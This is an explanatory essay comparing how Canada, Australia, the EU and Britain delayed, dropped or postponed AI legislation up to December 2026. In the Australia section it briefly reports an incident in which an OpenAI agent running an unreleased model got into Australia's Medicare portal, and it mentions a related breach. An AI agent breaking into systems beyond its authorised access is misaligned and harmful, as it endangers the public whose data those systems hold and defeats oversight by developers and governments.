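Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but left the term's definition to later regulations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In November 2023, the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, sent MPs amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models.

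The bill was still before MPs when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, which killed it. MPs had had it for almost 31 months by then, so lack of time only partly explains its failure. The Liberals won the election that April under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced the bill, but worries about competitiveness kept them from doing so. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and needed to concentrate on the economic benefits.

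In this case, the delay was mostly a good thing. The government hadn't consulted the public before introducing the act, and the official enforcing it would have worked for the same ministry that promotes the AI industry. The original text was also out of date within months. If MPs had passed it quickly, Canadian companies would have had a law with an undefined central term and no mention of the most important new kind of model. These problems justified rewriting the bill more than they justified abandoning it.

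### Australia's two reversals

In September 2024, Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. They included testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended that ministers pause the proposal until they had checked where existing laws fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory guardrails and relied instead on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

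The Productivity Commission's argument about growth and duplicated rules explains the reversal better than Husic's loss of his post after that May's election, though that may have contributed. Labor won re-election, so a change of governing party can't explain it. One official review undid another's work, which will happen more often as governments commission more reviews.

OpenAI's agent then got into the Medicare portal. The same government announced mandatory rules for frontier developers less than two months after the prime minister disclosed this, and less than a year after the National AI Plan. No election had been held in between and the competitiveness argument was no weaker, so the incident must have been the main reason for the change.

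The guardrails that Australia proposed in 2024 and later dropped probably wouldn't have prevented the breach. They were written for AI supplied or used in Australia, and the agent was running on an unreleased model in the United States. The newer rules are better suited to this kind of incident because they require frontier developers to report incidents quickly. But they don't help people unfairly rejected for a job or loan by an algorithm, and protecting those people was one of the main reasons for the 2024 proposal.

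### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's case is unusual because legislators postponed duties that were already law. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

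The late harmonised standards were one reason for the postponement, but legislators were also under pressure over competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In September 2025, he called for a pause on the high-risk rules. Two months later, the Commission proposed postponing them.

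The Commission's original proposal would have been enough to deal with late standards alone. It tied the start of the duties to the standards being ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a final limit. Legislators dropped the condition and kept the dates, which gives companies certainty but means the duties won't start sooner even if the standards bodies finish early.

The postponement is easier to defend than most. Without a standard, companies need lawyers to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, and small companies can't afford them as large ones can. The legislators also didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the Commission could still question OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn. But people treated unfairly by hiring software will wait another 16 months for these protections, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Standards bodies have also learned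 that legislators may postpone legal duties when standards are late.

### Britain's missing bill

Three British prime ministers from two parties have considered an AI law, and none has introduced one. In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government used a white paper to ask existing regulators to apply five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Ministers expected to legally require regulators to consider the principles once there was parliamentary time, but they never did.

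That August, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to include a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws planned for the next session. The speech on 7 November contained no such bill. The government had a duty to reply to the committee, but could do so after the speech. It replied on 16 November, nine days later, according to Bristows' *AI Governance Update*.

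The change of government appeared to make a law more likely, because Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024 said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the list of bills published with it didn't include one on AI.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June, it reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which would take at least another year. In November, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the Lords only that she could not confirm "the timing of any such Bill", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes debates.

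Lack of parliamentary time is a real constraint, but it explains less than ministers suggest. The same King's Speech promised the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025. The Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass that bill a year later, so a frontier AI bill introduced alongside it might not be law yet either. Even so, ministers chose to introduce the cyber security bill and not the AI bill.

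Backbenchers have tried to legislate instead. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, got a short AI regulation bill through the Lords in May 2024, but the general election ended it before MPs could consider it. In June 2026, he was still asking the government to end its "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a new reason for not legislating. He said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made developing a frontier language model there illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, about this claim, and he said Narayan was overstating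 the law. A developer that trains on copyrighted text without permission risks a civil lawsuit, but probably isn't committing a crime.

Even if Narayan were right, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in the UK. Most of the models AISI worries about come from abroad, so copyright law does little to protect British people from them.

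### The human rights committee and its reply

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the most detailed case for an AI law before Byrne's committee reported. It held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions and a requirement that developers and the businesses using their systems check for harm. The Joint Committee also discusses advance official approval for high-risk activities. Six of its 12 members, including its chair, Alex Sobel, belong to the governing party, so ministers can't easily dismiss its report as opposition politics.

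The committee hoped that continuity in government would help. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Narayan gave evidence in February. Narayan kept the AI brief when Burnham took office in July, but a minister who has already defended a policy in public is not the most likely person to change it. Sobel complained that the government lacked urgency, and TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports his warning that if the government took a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry, it would notice growing risks too late.

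The government had to reply by 14 November 2026. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* complained that the deadline had passed with no commitments. The government has since published its reply. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body, or a legal basis for AISI, and will keep the current framework under review.

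Neither the American task force nor the British committee has obtained a general AI law, although only the committee had a right to a government reply. The duty to reply did at least produce a public refusal that MPs can quote back to ministers. But ministers who describe a matter as "under review" don't say what evidence would change their minds, and a better convention would require them to.

### The AI Cabinet Committee

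Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November and will chair it himself. The Prime Minister's Office says its job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". British ministers use Cabinet committees to settle disagreements between departments, and a committee's decision binds the whole government. That could matter a lot for AI, because the department responsible for growth and the officials responsible for security may want different things. Companies will also find it harder to play one department off against another.

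The committee is not a regulator. Ministers normally keep such committees' papers secret, so outsiders may not learn whether it ever discussed a bill. The committee has the same two competing aims that have shaped British policy since 2023.

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd credits the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from AISI with changing his mind. As in Australia, an incident prompted government action after months of parliamentary argument had failed to, although Britain's response has so far been limited to a committee, more money and a review of departments' cyber defences.

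The British government had not announced a frontier AI bill by 4 December 2026. In his announcement, Burnham named only the cybersecurity bill. The government could announce an AI bill in the next King's Speech or when ministers reply to Byrne's committee, which wants one in the next session.

### Was Britain right to wait?

The best defence of the delay is that the bill Labour had in mind in 2024 would already look dated. In November 2024, Kyle said he wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence. Those agreements mainly covered testing models around the time of release, so a law based on them might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

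By waiting, Britain can also learn from legislation elsewhere. A bill drafted now could copy the Illinois rule on when the reporting period starts and avoid Canada's mistake of leaving its central term undefined. Ludlam and her colleagues add that an act takes too long to draft and carry out to deal with immediate risks, so it makes sense to spend money on defences first. They were writing about human rights, but the point applies at least as well to hacking.

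The defence works for the parts of a law that go out of date quickly, such as thresholds and required tests, but not for a legal right for AISI to examine models, which would have been as useful in 2024 as it is now. When the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, British officials had no power to insist on seeing it. A short act giving AISI access and requiring incident reports would have carried little risk of regulating the wrong thing. The main drawback would have been diplomatic friction if Washington had objected.

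Slow drafting is also a reason to start early. Britain's Online Safety Act took four and a half years from white paper to law. A frontier AI law that took as long from today would arrive in mid-2031. Ministers could shorten this by publishing a draft bill for a parliamentary committee to examine, as they did with online safety in 2021. They would not have to promise when to introduce it. Wiblin similarly advises American legislators to write good legislation while there is still time to think, because he expects the next serious incident to bring angry voters and many politicians who are new to the subject.
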